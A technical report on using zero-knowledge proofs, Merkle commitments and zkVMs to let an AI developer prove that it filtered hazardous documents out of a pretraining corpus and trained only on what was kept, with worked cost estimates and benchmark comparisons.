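# Zero-knowledge proofs that training data was filtered and that training used only what was kept

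## Background: data filtering, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Blockchain developers have done the most to bring such proofs into everyday use (Allen, Anchuri et al., *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The developer of a large language model could use one to show that it removed hazardous documents from its training text and trained only on the rest, while keeping both the text and the model secret.

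A hazard filter is a program that decides, document by document, what to remove from a pretraining corpus (the text from which a model first learns) because it could teach dangerous capabilities, such as virology that would help someone build a biological weapon. The raw corpus is the full set of documents before filtering, and the retained corpus is what remains afterwards. A developer would filter before pretraining because knowledge that a model never acquired is hard to add later. Safeguards added after pretraining mostly suppress what the model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training can undo them in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The paper's own models, pretrained on filtered text, resisted up to 10,000 such steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of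 biothreat-related text. Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities, but the models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt.

Outsiders currently have to take the developer's word that the filter ran. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, mentions filters against websites likely to contain unsafe content, but does not give their code or say how much they removed. The blog version of EleutherAI's filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, says that no developer who reports safety filtering describes the method, the quantity removed or the effect on the model. It attributes the general silence about pretraining to competition and fear of copyright suits. Testing the finished model would not prove that the filter ran, because a poor score on dangerous questions may come from refusal training rather than ignorance. Handing over a clean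 corpus would not prove it either, because the auditor could not tell whether the developer had trained on that corpus or another. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) examined each stage of building a model and found that the step from raw data to training data, where a hazard filter would run, was not fully verifiable. They knew of no implementation that covered the whole chain.

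### Commitments and Merkle trees

Before a developer can prove anything about a corpus, it has to specify which corpus it means. It can do this with a commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it, so that nobody can change the data later without being detected.

The textbook example of a commitment is a coin toss over the telephone. Alice calls heads or tails before Bob tosses, but she does not want him to know her call until the coin has landed, so she sends him a hash of it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits (32 bytes), and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. If Alice hashed only the word, Bob could hash "heads" and "tails" himself and see which one matched, so she hashes the word together with a long random number. After the toss she reveals the word and the number, and Bob checks that they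 give the same hash. Balan and colleagues call such a commitment hiding, because it reveals nothing about the call, and binding, because Alice cannot later reveal a different call that matches the hash.

The random number is as important when committing to a corpus as when committing to a coin flip. Without it, anyone could hash a Wikipedia article or a virology paper and look for a match among the developer's published hashes.

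A single hash of the whole corpus would bind the developer, but checking one document against it would require hashing the whole corpus again. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four documents, d₁ to d₄, the developer hashes each one together with its random number to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes these in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and then hashes the two results into a root, R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄). The 32-byte root is the commitment. To show that d₃ is the third document, the developer gives the auditor d₃, its random number and the membership path, which consists of the two hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes h₃ from the document and its random number, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, then compares the result with the published root. Changing even a comma in d₃ would change h₃, h₃₄ and the root, so the comparison would fail.

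Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one hash to each membership path. A corpus of 15 billion documents therefore needs 34 levels, and a membership path of 34 hashes takes up 1,088 bytes. Building the tree is the larger job, because the developer has to hash the full text of every document once and then compute about 15 billion further hashes to combine the results.

A root only fixes a list of documents. A developer can commit to a corpus full of hazardous text as easily as to a clean one, and the two roots look equally random. The developer needs a proof to show something about the documents without revealing them.

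### What a proof guarantees

A prover makes a proof, and a verifier checks it. Here the prover is the developer, and the verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or any member of the public.

A simple game illustrates the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. A colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to him, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. In each round, the verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. This illustrates completeness, which means that an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of answering correctly in all twenty of twenty rounds. This illustrates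 soundness, which means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. The game is also zero-knowledge, which means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, not even which ball is red. He knows before each round what the honest answer will be, so he could have written the whole conversation himself and cannot learn anything more from it.

In practice, the statement is public and the prover holds a witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. A crude statement about filtering might be "I know a list of documents whose Merkle root is R, and the filter accepts every one of them." In this version, the root and the filter are public, and the documents and their random numbers are the witness.

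The developer has to prove that it holds a clean corpus with root R. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. A proof that such a corpus exists would be worthless, because some possible collection of harmless text almost certainly hashes to R, whatever the developer actually trained on. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256. There are twice as many 257-bit strings as there are outputs, so two of those strings must share a hash. Proving that such a pair exists is therefore trivial, but nobody has produced one.

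A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it takes far less work than redoing the computation. Allen and colleagues point out that people often confuse succinctness with zero knowledge. Many blockchain systems with "zk" in their names compress thousands of public transactions into one short proof but hide nothing. An auditor of a hazard filter needs both properties, because the corpus is confidential and too big to go through again. The usual tool that offers both is a zk-SNARK, or zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the prover publishes one file, which anyone can check later without contacting the prover. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against a prover with realistic computing power.

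*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof system as three algorithms. The first takes the computation and produces a public proving key and a public verification key. The second takes the proving key, the public input and the witness, and produces the proof. The third takes the verification key, the public input and the proof, but not the witness, and accepts or rejects the proof.

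### From a program to equations

Proof systems do not work on programs directly. They work on equations between numbers, so somebody (or some compiler) has to translate. Consider a toy filter in three lines, where `a` is the number of listed terms in a document's title, `b` the number in its body and `n` its length in tokens:

```
s = 2*a + b
keep = 0 if s >= 4 else 1
out = keep * n
```

The output is the number of tokens that go into the retained corpus: all of them, or none.

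The numbers in the equations belong to a finite field, which here works like a clock with a prime number of hours. On a 97-hour clock, 60 + 50 is 13. Division also works. Since 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 on this clock, 49 serves as one half. Real systems use primes of roughly 31 to 256 bits. This arithmetic suits proofs well because it is exact and never overflows, but its numbers have no order. On the 97-hour clock, 90 is the same number as −7, so we can't say whether it is greater than 5.

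The first line of the program translates as it stands, into s = 2a + b. The third does too: out = keep · n. The second line is the trouble, because it compares. The standard remedy is to write a number out in bits. Suppose that s lies between 0 and 15 (guaranteeing this takes some equations of its own). Then s + 12 lies between 12 and 27, and its bit worth 16 is set exactly when s is at least 4. So the prover supplies five extra values, c₀ to c₄, which must satisfy

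s + 12 = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + 16c₄

and, for each of the five, c · (c − 1) = 0, an equation that only 0 and 1 solve. The decision is then keep = 1 − c₄.

If a document has one listed term in the title and three in the body, s is 5 and s + 12 is 17, or 16 + 1. So c₄ is 1, keep is 0, and the document is removed. A dishonest prover who wanted to keep it would have to set c₄ to 0, but then no values of c₀ to c₃ satisfy all the equations, because four bits can represent at most 15. Setting c₀ to 3 and c₁, c₂ and c₃ to 1 gives 17, but then c₀ · (c₀ − 1) is 6, and it must be 0.

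Each of these equations is a constraint, and together they form an arithmetic circuit. Three lines have become nine constraints, seven of which come from a comparison that a processor carries out in one instruction. In the general form that Peng and colleagues give, the circuit is a function C of the public input x and the witness w, and the prover claims to know a w for which C(x, w) = 0.

The verifier still has to be convinced that a million constraints hold without looking at a million values. The trick is to turn many equations into one random test. For each constraint, subtract the right side from the left and call the difference e. An honest prover has e = 0 everywhere. The prover first commits to all the values. Only then does the verifier pick a random field element r and ask whether

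e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + e_N r^(N−1) = 0.

If even one difference is not zero, the left side is a non-zero polynomial in r of degree at most N − 1, which has at most N − 1 roots. A cheating prover therefore passes the test with a probability of at most (N − 1)/p, where p is the size of the field. For a million constraints and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, that is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. The same test would be useless on the 97-hour clock, so real systems draw r from a far larger field. Special commitments let the prover answer questions about such polynomials without revealing the underlying values, and the sumcheck protocol is one efficient way to organise the questions. To do without a live verifier, the prover computes r by hashing its own commitments, because it cannot steer the hash towards a value that would help it cheat.

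Proving a computation takes much more work than running it, and nearly all of that extra work falls on the prover rather than the verifier. Some of it comes from translating the program into a circuit. Each comparison, rounding or bit operation becomes many constraints, and because a circuit has a fixed shape, the prover usually has to compute both branches of an "if" although the program takes only one. The prover also has to keep every intermediate value until the proof is finished, which for a neural network means billions of numbers, whereas an ordinary run discards s as soon as it has the decision. Finally, the prover builds polynomials from these values, evaluates them at many points, and hashes the results or combines them on an elliptic curve. A single addition in the original program may therefore require hundreds or thousands of machine instructions to prove.

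### Prover overhead

The usual measure of the burden is the prover overhead, which is the resources needed to prove a computation divided by the resources needed just to run it. An overhead of 1,000 means that proving takes a thousand times the resources of running. Published figures differ in whether they compare time, operations or money.

An early benchmark by the company Modulus Labs shows how much a proof's overhead depends on the hardware used for comparison. Allen and colleagues report that a large cloud server took on the order of a minute to prove one run of a small neural network that performs 22 billion multiply-adds, or 44 billion operations. If the same server's processor can run ordinary neural networks at a trillion operations a second, it would run this one in 0.044 seconds, and the proof would take about 1,400 times as long. But people who care about speed usually run neural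 networks on graphics processors (GPUs). The H100, the GPU on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, sustained about 340 trillion operations a second during that training. At that rate it would run the small network in 0.13 milliseconds, and the proof would take about 470,000 times as long. If the server and the GPU rent for the same hourly price, the proof would also cost about 470,000 times as much as running the network on the GPU.

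Counting operations can also be misleading. An author may report three field operations for each original operation and call the overhead threefold, but a processor needs dozens of instructions to multiply two 256-bit field elements, while a GPU performs thousands of a neural network's low-precision multiplications in each clock cycle. A developer deciding whether to pay for a proof needs to know how much it costs compared with running the original computation on the hardware it would actually have used.

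For comparison, Allen and colleagues report an overhead of under 7 per cent for running an 8-billion-parameter language model inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected region of a chip that signs a statement about which program it ran. The guarantee depends on trusting the manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs only mathematical assumptions.

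### A worked example

Estimating the total cost of a proof from its overhead requires a baseline workload. The example here is a developer with a raw corpus of 15 trillion tokens, in 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. At about four bytes a token, this is 60 terabytes of text. The hazard filter has two stages, modelled on O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The first is a blocklist, which only looks for listed terms. It passes 90 per cent of the documents into the retained corpus and sends the other 1.5 billion to the second stage, a neural-network classifier with 0.4 billion parameters. The documents that the classifier accepts also join the retained corpus. The developer then trains a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

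Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, the approximation that *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models. Running a finished network takes about two, because it needs only the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and triples the computation. For 405 billion parameters and the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta reports, training therefore takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. (A training run somewhat longer than the retained corpus repeats some documents.) The classifier reads 1.5 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter and token, which takes 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about one thirty-thousandth of the computation for training.

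Estimates of the training run's cost depend on the method used. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model, which comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives an estimate of $170 million, based on cloud rental prices. The main method in Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* instead adds up hardware depreciation and energy costs. The example uses $100 million, a round number between the first two estimates.

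This report also assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is now low. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at two providers that rent by the hour. For a developer without a long contract, every GPU cost below would be about twice as high. The $2 price is also inconsistent with the assumed training cost of $100 million, because the training would cost only $62 million at that price. As a result, the cost of a proof priced at $2 an hour is understated by a factor of about 1.6 when given as a share of the training cost.

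| Item | Size | Operations | Cost of simply running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 15 billion documents, 15 trillion tokens, 60 TB | – | – |
| Blocklist | reads all 15 billion documents, passes 13.5 billion | text search, no neural network | small |
| Classifier, 0.4 billion parameters | reads 1.5 billion documents, 1.5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 1,000 GPU-hours, $2,000 |
| Training run, 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $100 million |

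This report uses Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, because its developer published the parameter count, training tokens, operations and GPU-hours. The frontier runs of 2026 have no published compute estimates, but they are probably much larger. Stanford HAI cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. Proving a larger training run would take more computation, while the computation needed to prove the filter depends only on the corpus and the classifier.

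The $2,000 estimate for the classifier is a lower bound, because it assumes that a GPU running a small network on short documents sustains the same 340 trillion operations a second as the GPUs in Meta's cluster did when training a huge one. In practice, the whole filtering run of O'Brien and colleagues occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, for a training set of 550 billion tokens. Scaled up to 15 trillion tokens, the run would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost $157,000. If a vendor promised to prove the classifier at an overhead of 1,000, the bill might therefore be $2 million or $157 million, depending on whether the overhead multiplied the arithmetic or the GPU-hours billed. The same overhead on the training run would bring its cost to $100 billion.

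## Deciding what to prove and what to keep secret

Because these proofs take so much computation, a developer needs to know exactly what it has to prove, and to whom. The claim "We filtered the data and trained only on what was left" combines five statements, and a developer could lie about any one of them while the other four were true.

### The claim as five statements

| Statement | Public inputs | Witness |
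|---|---|---|
| This commitment fixes the raw corpus. | Root of the raw corpus, number of documents | The documents and their random numbers |
| This filter gave these decisions on every document. | Root of the raw corpus, the filter, root of the decisions | The documents, their random numbers and the decisions |
| The retained corpus is exactly what passed. | Roots of the raw corpus, the decisions and the retained corpus | The decisions, and the place of each retained document in both lists |
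| Every training batch came from the retained corpus. | Root of the retained corpus, the code that turns text into tokens, root of the batches | The retained documents, the batches, and the source of each piece of text |
| The final weights came from those batches. | Root of the batches, the training code, the starting weights or the seed that generates them, a commitment to the final weights | The batches, and the weights after every step |

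The decisions are a list of 15 billion ones and zeros, about 1.9 gigabytes, and the developer commits to them the same way it commits to the documents.

The first statement needs hardly any proof, because the developer only has to publish the root. Without a root, the developer could filter one set of documents and show an auditor a different set.

The proof about the filter has to cover every document. A raw corpus of 15 billion documents could contain 15,000 that explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a proof covering 99.9999 per cent of the corpus could miss them all. The proof also has to specify the exact filter, including its settings. A classifier that scores each document between 0 and 1 removes nothing if the developer sets the removal threshold at 1.1.

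Without the word "exactly" in the third statement, the developer could run the filter honestly, reject those 15,000 documents, and then put them back by committing to a retained corpus that includes them. The developer could also drop documents that passed, which would not harm safety but would make any published removal figures wrong.

A developer could have a clean retained corpus and still train on the raw one, so it has to prove that every batch came from the retained corpus. It could also keep a perfect record of clean batches and then release a different model from the one trained on them.

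A developer can also cheat more subtly through the starting weights, which are normally random numbers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the approved data. If the developer can pass off the result of the first training as its starting weights, every later step will pass verification. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) mention the extreme case, in which the developer declares the finished model to be the starting point. They add that statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random are too loose to stop this kind of cheating. It is safer to generate the starting weights from a public seed by a published procedure.

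The committed weights also have to be the ones that people use. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training helps a user only if the user can tell that the service is running that model. For an open-weight model, the developer can reveal the random number used in the commitment, and anyone can then hash the downloaded file with that number and compare the result with the commitment. If people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, each answer would need its own proof, tied to the same commitment.

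The developer can prove the five statements separately and link them through their commitments. The root of the retained corpus appears in both the third and fourth statements, and the verifier only has to check that the two 32-byte strings match. Balan and colleagues prefer this to a single proof, which might need a redesign for every new model architecture and data format. A proof system that is efficient for one step may also be inefficient for another.

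Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six steps: checking the raw data, extraction and analysis, training, evaluation, inference (running the finished model) and unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data). The five statements cover the first three. Balan and colleagues found proof systems for training, evaluation, inference and unlearning, though many handled only small models. The gap is extraction and analysis, which includes the hazard filter and is not fully verifiable in current pipelines.

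They split this gap into two parts. The first is selecting the training data from the raw data. If an AI model does the selecting, they suggest proving each run of that model and combining the proofs. They also cite a system by Singh and colleagues that proves simple operations such as filtering, sorting and joining tables, but not training. The second part is converting the selected data into the form that the training code reads. For images, this may mean decompressing a file, and for text it means splitting documents into tokens and packing the tokens into fixed-length sequences. A proof about batches therefore has to include the conversion code too.

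### Data outside the commitment

None of the five statements shows that the committed raw corpus is all the data the developer holds. The developer could prove that the corpus contains all of a public web crawl, but that would not rule out other documents stored elsewhere.

Research on proofs of training generally assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption, notes that earlier work does too, and excludes from its threat model a developer who freely chooses or forges the dataset. It leaves authenticity to trusted data sources, external authentication or further proofs. Some cameras authenticate photographs by signing each one as they take it, but most web text carries no comparable signature.

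Testing the finished model does not solve the problem either. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. They call the second check very difficult because the auditor has to know which undisclosed documents to test for.

How much the hidden collection matters depends on whether the developer has proved the last two statements, which cover where its batches and final weights came from. If it has, documents outside the commitment cannot have influenced those weights, though the developer could still use them to train another model or to train the same one further. If it has proved only the first three statements, it can train on the hidden collection without making any of them false.

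Even with a complete chain, a developer could still rewrite hazardous documents before committing to them so that they pass the filter. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) name manipulated data as one of two major limitations of ZkAudit, their system for proving training and then answering audit questions. The other is that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture.

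### Succinctness and zero knowledge

A succinct proof lets the verifier check the filtering without running the filter on 60 terabytes of text. Keeping the developer's secrets hidden requires a separate property, zero knowledge. A developer that uses a succinct proof in the mistaken belief that it is private may reveal its corpus or its classifier.

A proof of only a few kilobytes can still leak a lot about the witness. Nicolas Mohnblatt of Bain Capital Crypto, an investment firm with a research group, explains why in *Chosen-Instance Attack* (2024). Many proof systems encode the witness as a polynomial and let the verifier learn the polynomial's value at a random point. Each proof therefore reveals at least one fact about the witness, unless the designers have added something to hide it.

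Suppose a tiny classifier has three secret weights, 5, 12 and 7, which the prover encodes on the 97-hour clock as f(x) = 5 + 12x + 7x². Three proofs each reveal one value: f(2) = 57, f(3) = 7 and f(5) = 46. Only one polynomial of degree 2 or less fits all three values, so anyone who collects the proofs can solve for the weights. In general, d + 1 values are enough to recover a polynomial of degree d.

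An attacker would need about 400 million values to reconstruct the classifier in the worked example, which has 0.4 billion weights. The classifier reads 1.5 billion documents, so if the developer published a separate proof for each one, the proofs would leak more than enough values even if each revealed only one. Proof systems based on hashing usually reveal 20 to 50 values per proof, so 8 to 20 million proofs would be enough. The attack works only if the weights sit in their own polynomial, which stays the same from one proof to the next. Combining many documents into each proof would leak fewer values. But Mohnblatt warns that even a single proof can act as a fingerprint of its witness, which might let an outsider who suspects that a particular article is in the corpus test that guess.

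Adding zero knowledge used to be computationally demanding for zkVMs, the virtual machines that run an ordinary program and prove that it ran correctly. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, most zkVMs do not hide the witness by themselves. Users have to wrap the proof, which means proving inside a second, zero-knowledge system that the first proof is valid. Wrapping takes a lot of computation and often requires a trusted setup, a ceremony that generates public parameters. If the participants kept the ceremony's secrets, they could forge proofs.

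a16z crypto, which is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a cheaper method in its own zkVM, Jolt. The leak in Jolt came from the sumcheck protocol, in which the prover sends a few numbers in each round and those numbers depend on the witness. The new version sends commitments to the numbers instead. It then adds a small proof that the hidden numbers would have passed the verifier's checks. To stop this second proof from leaking, the prover first blends the real values with a random solution to the same equations. a16z crypto reports that all this adds about 3 kilobytes to the proof, with "essentially no increase in prover time".

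That is the maker's own claim, but it is plausible because the extra work depends on the number of rounds, not on the size of the computation. A sum of a trillion terms takes only about 40 rounds. Hiding the documents in the commitment also adds little data. A 32-byte random number for each of 15 billion documents takes up 480 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of the size of the corpus.

Most of the computation goes into producing a proof at all, whether or not it hides anything. *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, from a16z crypto, puts the Jolt prover's work at just under 100,000 times that of running the program, and that of other zkVMs at around a million times. If hiding really adds almost no work, a developer that has decided to produce a succinct proof has little reason to leave out zero knowledge.

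A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness, so it does not protect every secret. Balan and colleagues note that the circuit usually exposes the model's architecture and training procedure, which a developer may regard as trade secrets. They suggest that a regulator could check the proof privately and publish a certificate, although the public would then have to trust the regulator.

### Three verifiers

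An auditor who is allowed to see everything can check the filter by rerunning it. The auditor hashes the 60 terabytes, compares the root with the published one, runs the filter and compares its decisions with the original ones. The auditor could also run the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens to avoid relying on the blocklist. That takes 2 × 0.4 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, somewhat faster than Meta's GPUs ran in training, this takes about 8,300 GPU-hours, or $17,000 at $2 an hour.

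The real cost would probably be higher. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run, repeating the ordinary two-stage filter would cost $157,000. Running the classifier on every document might cost up to ten times as much, or about $1.6 million, which is still less than 2 per cent of the cost of the $100 million training run. GPUs can round the same calculation differently, so a few documents with scores very close to the threshold might get a different decision on the auditor's hardware, but the auditor could look at those individually.

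A trusted auditor with access therefore does not need a proof of the filtering. But repeating the training run would cost another $100 million. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even their auditor, who has full access to the data and the weights, reruns only a small part of the training.

Many developers would refuse such access. An auditor would have to see trade secrets, understand large-scale training and keep the material safe from theft. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that in many cases no third party is trusted by both sides. They consider multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together while keeping their inputs hidden. They roughly estimate that training even an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against participants who cheat,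 would require up to 5 petabytes of communication, which would cost $450,000 in network fees.

An auditor who may see the filter but not the corpus can do the part of the audit that needs judgement, which is to read the code, check the threshold and test the classifier on hazardous documents the auditor supplies. The auditor then needs a proof, with the documents as the witness, that the developer ran this filter on the committed corpus. The developer need not worry about such proofs leaking the classifier's weights, because the auditor can already see them.

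The developer might avoid even this proof by showing the auditor a sample, which Shen and colleagues class as subset access. After the developer commits to the raw corpus and the filtering decisions, the auditor picks a million documents at random. The developer reveals them with their decisions and membership paths, and the auditor runs the classifier on them. Running the classifier takes 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about half an hour on one GPU, and costs about a dollar.

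If the developer had falsified one decision in 100,000, or 150,000 decisions in all, the sample would miss all of them only about once in 22,000 attempts. But if the developer had let through only the 15,000 pathogen documents, the sample would miss them all 37 per cent of the time. To rule out a small number of smuggled documents, the auditor has to read the whole corpus or check a proof that covers it.

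The public usually sees neither the corpus nor the filter. If the developer keeps the filter secret and publishes only a commitment to it, a proof shows only that some program made the decisions, and that program might accept everything. Publishing the filter would help people write hazardous text that passes it, and the blocklist would reveal which terms the developer considers dangerous. As a compromise, an auditor could examine the filter and vouch for its commitment. The public would then rely on the auditor's opinion of the filter, while the proof would show that the developer had applied it to every document.

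Methods that need less computation do not yet serve this audience well. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record of a training run that outsiders can check without repeating the run. A developer that says it applied a hazard filter is claiming that it withheld certain documents from training, and a verifier needs the training data, not just the finished weights, to test such a claim with this method.

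Choi and colleagues discuss countries that do not trust each other's claims about militarily significant AI systems. Two such countries would struggle to agree on an auditor to read both corpora, so neither could rely on the $17,000 check. A proof might be worth many times that price to them.

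## Proving ordinary preprocessing code with a zkVM

The hazard filter in the worked example begins with a blocklist, which is one of several ordinary programs that handle a document before training. A developer starting from a web crawl first extracts the text from the HTML, leaving out menus and scripts. It then normalises the text, for example by replacing different Unicode versions of a letter with one, and removes duplicate pages. The blocklist and the classifier run on the result, and a tokeniser splits the retained text into tokens.

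In principle, an engineer could write a circuit for each of these programs by hand, like the nine constraints of the toy filter. But a circuit has a fixed shape, while the work these programs do varies with the document. An HTML parser must handle unclosed tags and nesting of any depth, so its circuit would have to be large enough for the most complex page it might receive. A tokeniser keeps merging pieces of text until none of its many thousands of merge rules applies. The engineer would also have to redesign the circuit after each bug fix. Balan and colleagues found that research on proving data transformations has concentrated on images, and they cite a survey that found few attempts to prove preprocessing for machine learning. PhotoProof, an early image system, took 306 seconds to prove an edit to a picture 128 pixels square, and a later system was about a hundred times faster.

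A zkVM needs only one circuit, which describes a simple processor, and the developer compiles an ordinary program to run on it. Succinct, which makes the zkVM SP1, claims that this takes less than a hundredth of the development time of custom circuits. In one of its tests, on checking Merkle proofs, SP1 was faster than Succinct's own custom circuit because a program can skip work that a fixed circuit has to do.

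### How a zkVM proves a program

The developer writes the blocklist program in a language such as Rust and compiles it to RISC-V, the open instruction set that the zkVMs SP1, RISC Zero and Jolt all use. The verifier uses a hash of the compiled program to identify which program the proof is about. If the developer wants to keep the list of terms secret, the program can read it as part of the witness and check it against a published commitment.

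The prover then runs the program and records an execution trace, a table with one row for each cycle (roughly, each instruction). Each row holds the position in the program, the instruction, the values it used and the result. CertiK's *Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines (ZKVMs) in Practice* notes that proving fails if the trace is missing a register or has a memory access out of order.

The same constraints apply to every row. If the instruction is an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs, less 2³² if the sum overflows a 32-bit register. The next row must hold the next instruction in the program, unless the current instruction is a jump. Many zkVMs check some of these rules with lookup arguments, which prove that values appear in a fixed table. Jolt relies on lookups especially heavily, because a processor repeats the same few operations millions of times and a lookup argument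 takes less computation per lookup as the number of lookups grows.

Constraints on neighbouring rows cannot check memory, because a program may read a value it wrote a million cycles earlier. Suppose the blocklist program keeps its count of listed terms at address 40. In cycle 100 it finds a first term and writes 1 there. In cycle 900 it finds a second term and reads the count to add one. A dishonest prover would like the read to return 0, so that the final count is 1 and the document passes.

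One standard remedy is to make the prover supply a second copy of the memory log, sorted by address and then by cycle:

| Address | Cycle | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | write | 1 |
| 40 | 900 | read | 1 |
| 44 | 250 | write | 7 |

In this order, each read must return the value in the row above it, which is again a constraint on neighbouring rows. The prover must also show that the sorted log contains the same entries as the original. After the prover has committed to both logs, the verifier picks random numbers r and s. Each entry becomes a single number, e = address + s · cycle + s² · value + s³ · action, where action is 0 for a read and 1 for a write. The prover then shows that the product (r − e₁)(r − e₂)(r − e₃) is the same for both logs. If any entry differs, the products agree only with negligible probability, for the same reason that a cheating prover fails the random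 test on a list of constraints. Jolt doesn't use a sorted copy and checks memory with the sumcheck protocol.

A long trace does not fit in a computer's memory. The usual solution, described in the Ethereum Foundation's (2026) requirements for zkVM designs, is to split the trace, which can be up to a billion instructions long, into segments. The prover makes a proof for each segment, including the state of the processor and memory at its start and end. A recursive proof then shows that two segment proofs are valid and that the first segment ends in the state where the second begins. The prover keeps combining proofs in pairs until one remains. In *Proving CPU Executions in Small Space*, Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) describe an alternative for Jolt that saves memory without recursion. They estimate that it may take well under twice as long.

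The developer applies the blocklist to each document separately, so it can split the corpus into batches and prove them on any number of machines. A batch of 1,000 documents contains 4 million bytes. At 10 to 100 cycles per byte, its trace has 40 to 400 million rows. The corpus has 15 million such batches, and 24 rounds of folding combine their proofs into one.

The program also has to check that it received the committed documents. *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum* (Hagopian, 2025) describes the same arrangement for blockchains, where the prover supplies a block's data together with hashes that tie it to a known root, so the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it. For a corpus, the program would hash the documents in each batch and check them against the published Merkle root.

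This hashing is awkward for a zkVM. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits. A real processor does these operations in single instructions, but most zkVMs represent data as elements of a prime field. Developers therefore add precompiles, which are hand-made circuits for frequent operations. To compute a hash, the program calls the precompile, and the proof system connects the inputs and outputs to the main trace.

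### Throughput and price

A zkVM's proving speed depends on the operation, because a precompile can make one operation much faster to prove without changing the others. In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani timed SP1 and RISC Zero on Ethereum operations, using four RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. SP1 needed about 63 nanoseconds per cycle for the simplest operation and 930 for an elliptic-curve addition. RISC Zero was about ten times faster than SP1 at proving SHA-256, but about twelve times slower on Keccak, another hash function. Oshitani attributes such gaps to precompiles that one system has and the other lacks.

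Many published comparisons come from competitors. ZKsync tested its own zkVM, Airbender, against SP1 and RISC Zero on an H100 in 2025. Airbender proved 21.8 million cycles a second, SP1 3.45 million and RISC Zero 1.1 million. With recursion included, Airbender's lead over SP1 fell from about sixfold to between 2.5 and 4 times, which suggests that recursion takes up much of Airbender's time. Starknet, which also has a competing system, published a test from July 2025 run on a server's 24-core processor without a GPU. For 32,768 steps of the Fibonacci sequence, Jolt took 3.2 seconds, SP1 15.0 and RISC Zero 17.1. Doubling the number of steps added 2.0 seconds for Jolt, 3.2 for SP1 and 12.1 for RISC Zero, so most of SP1's time on the shorter run was fixed start-up time. Hagopian's team at the Ethereum Foundation ignores Fibonacci tests because they are a poor guide to performance on real programs.

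The newest figures for Jolt come from its developer, a16z crypto. *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports over 2 million cycles a second on a MacBook's processor and over 10 million with its GPU. It reports a prover overhead of a factor of roughly 10,000, down from just under 100,000 in August 2025. The new version does not yet have zero knowledge, which a16z crypto promises in a companion paper. An older version based on elliptic curves runs at about 4 million cycles a second on the same GPU.

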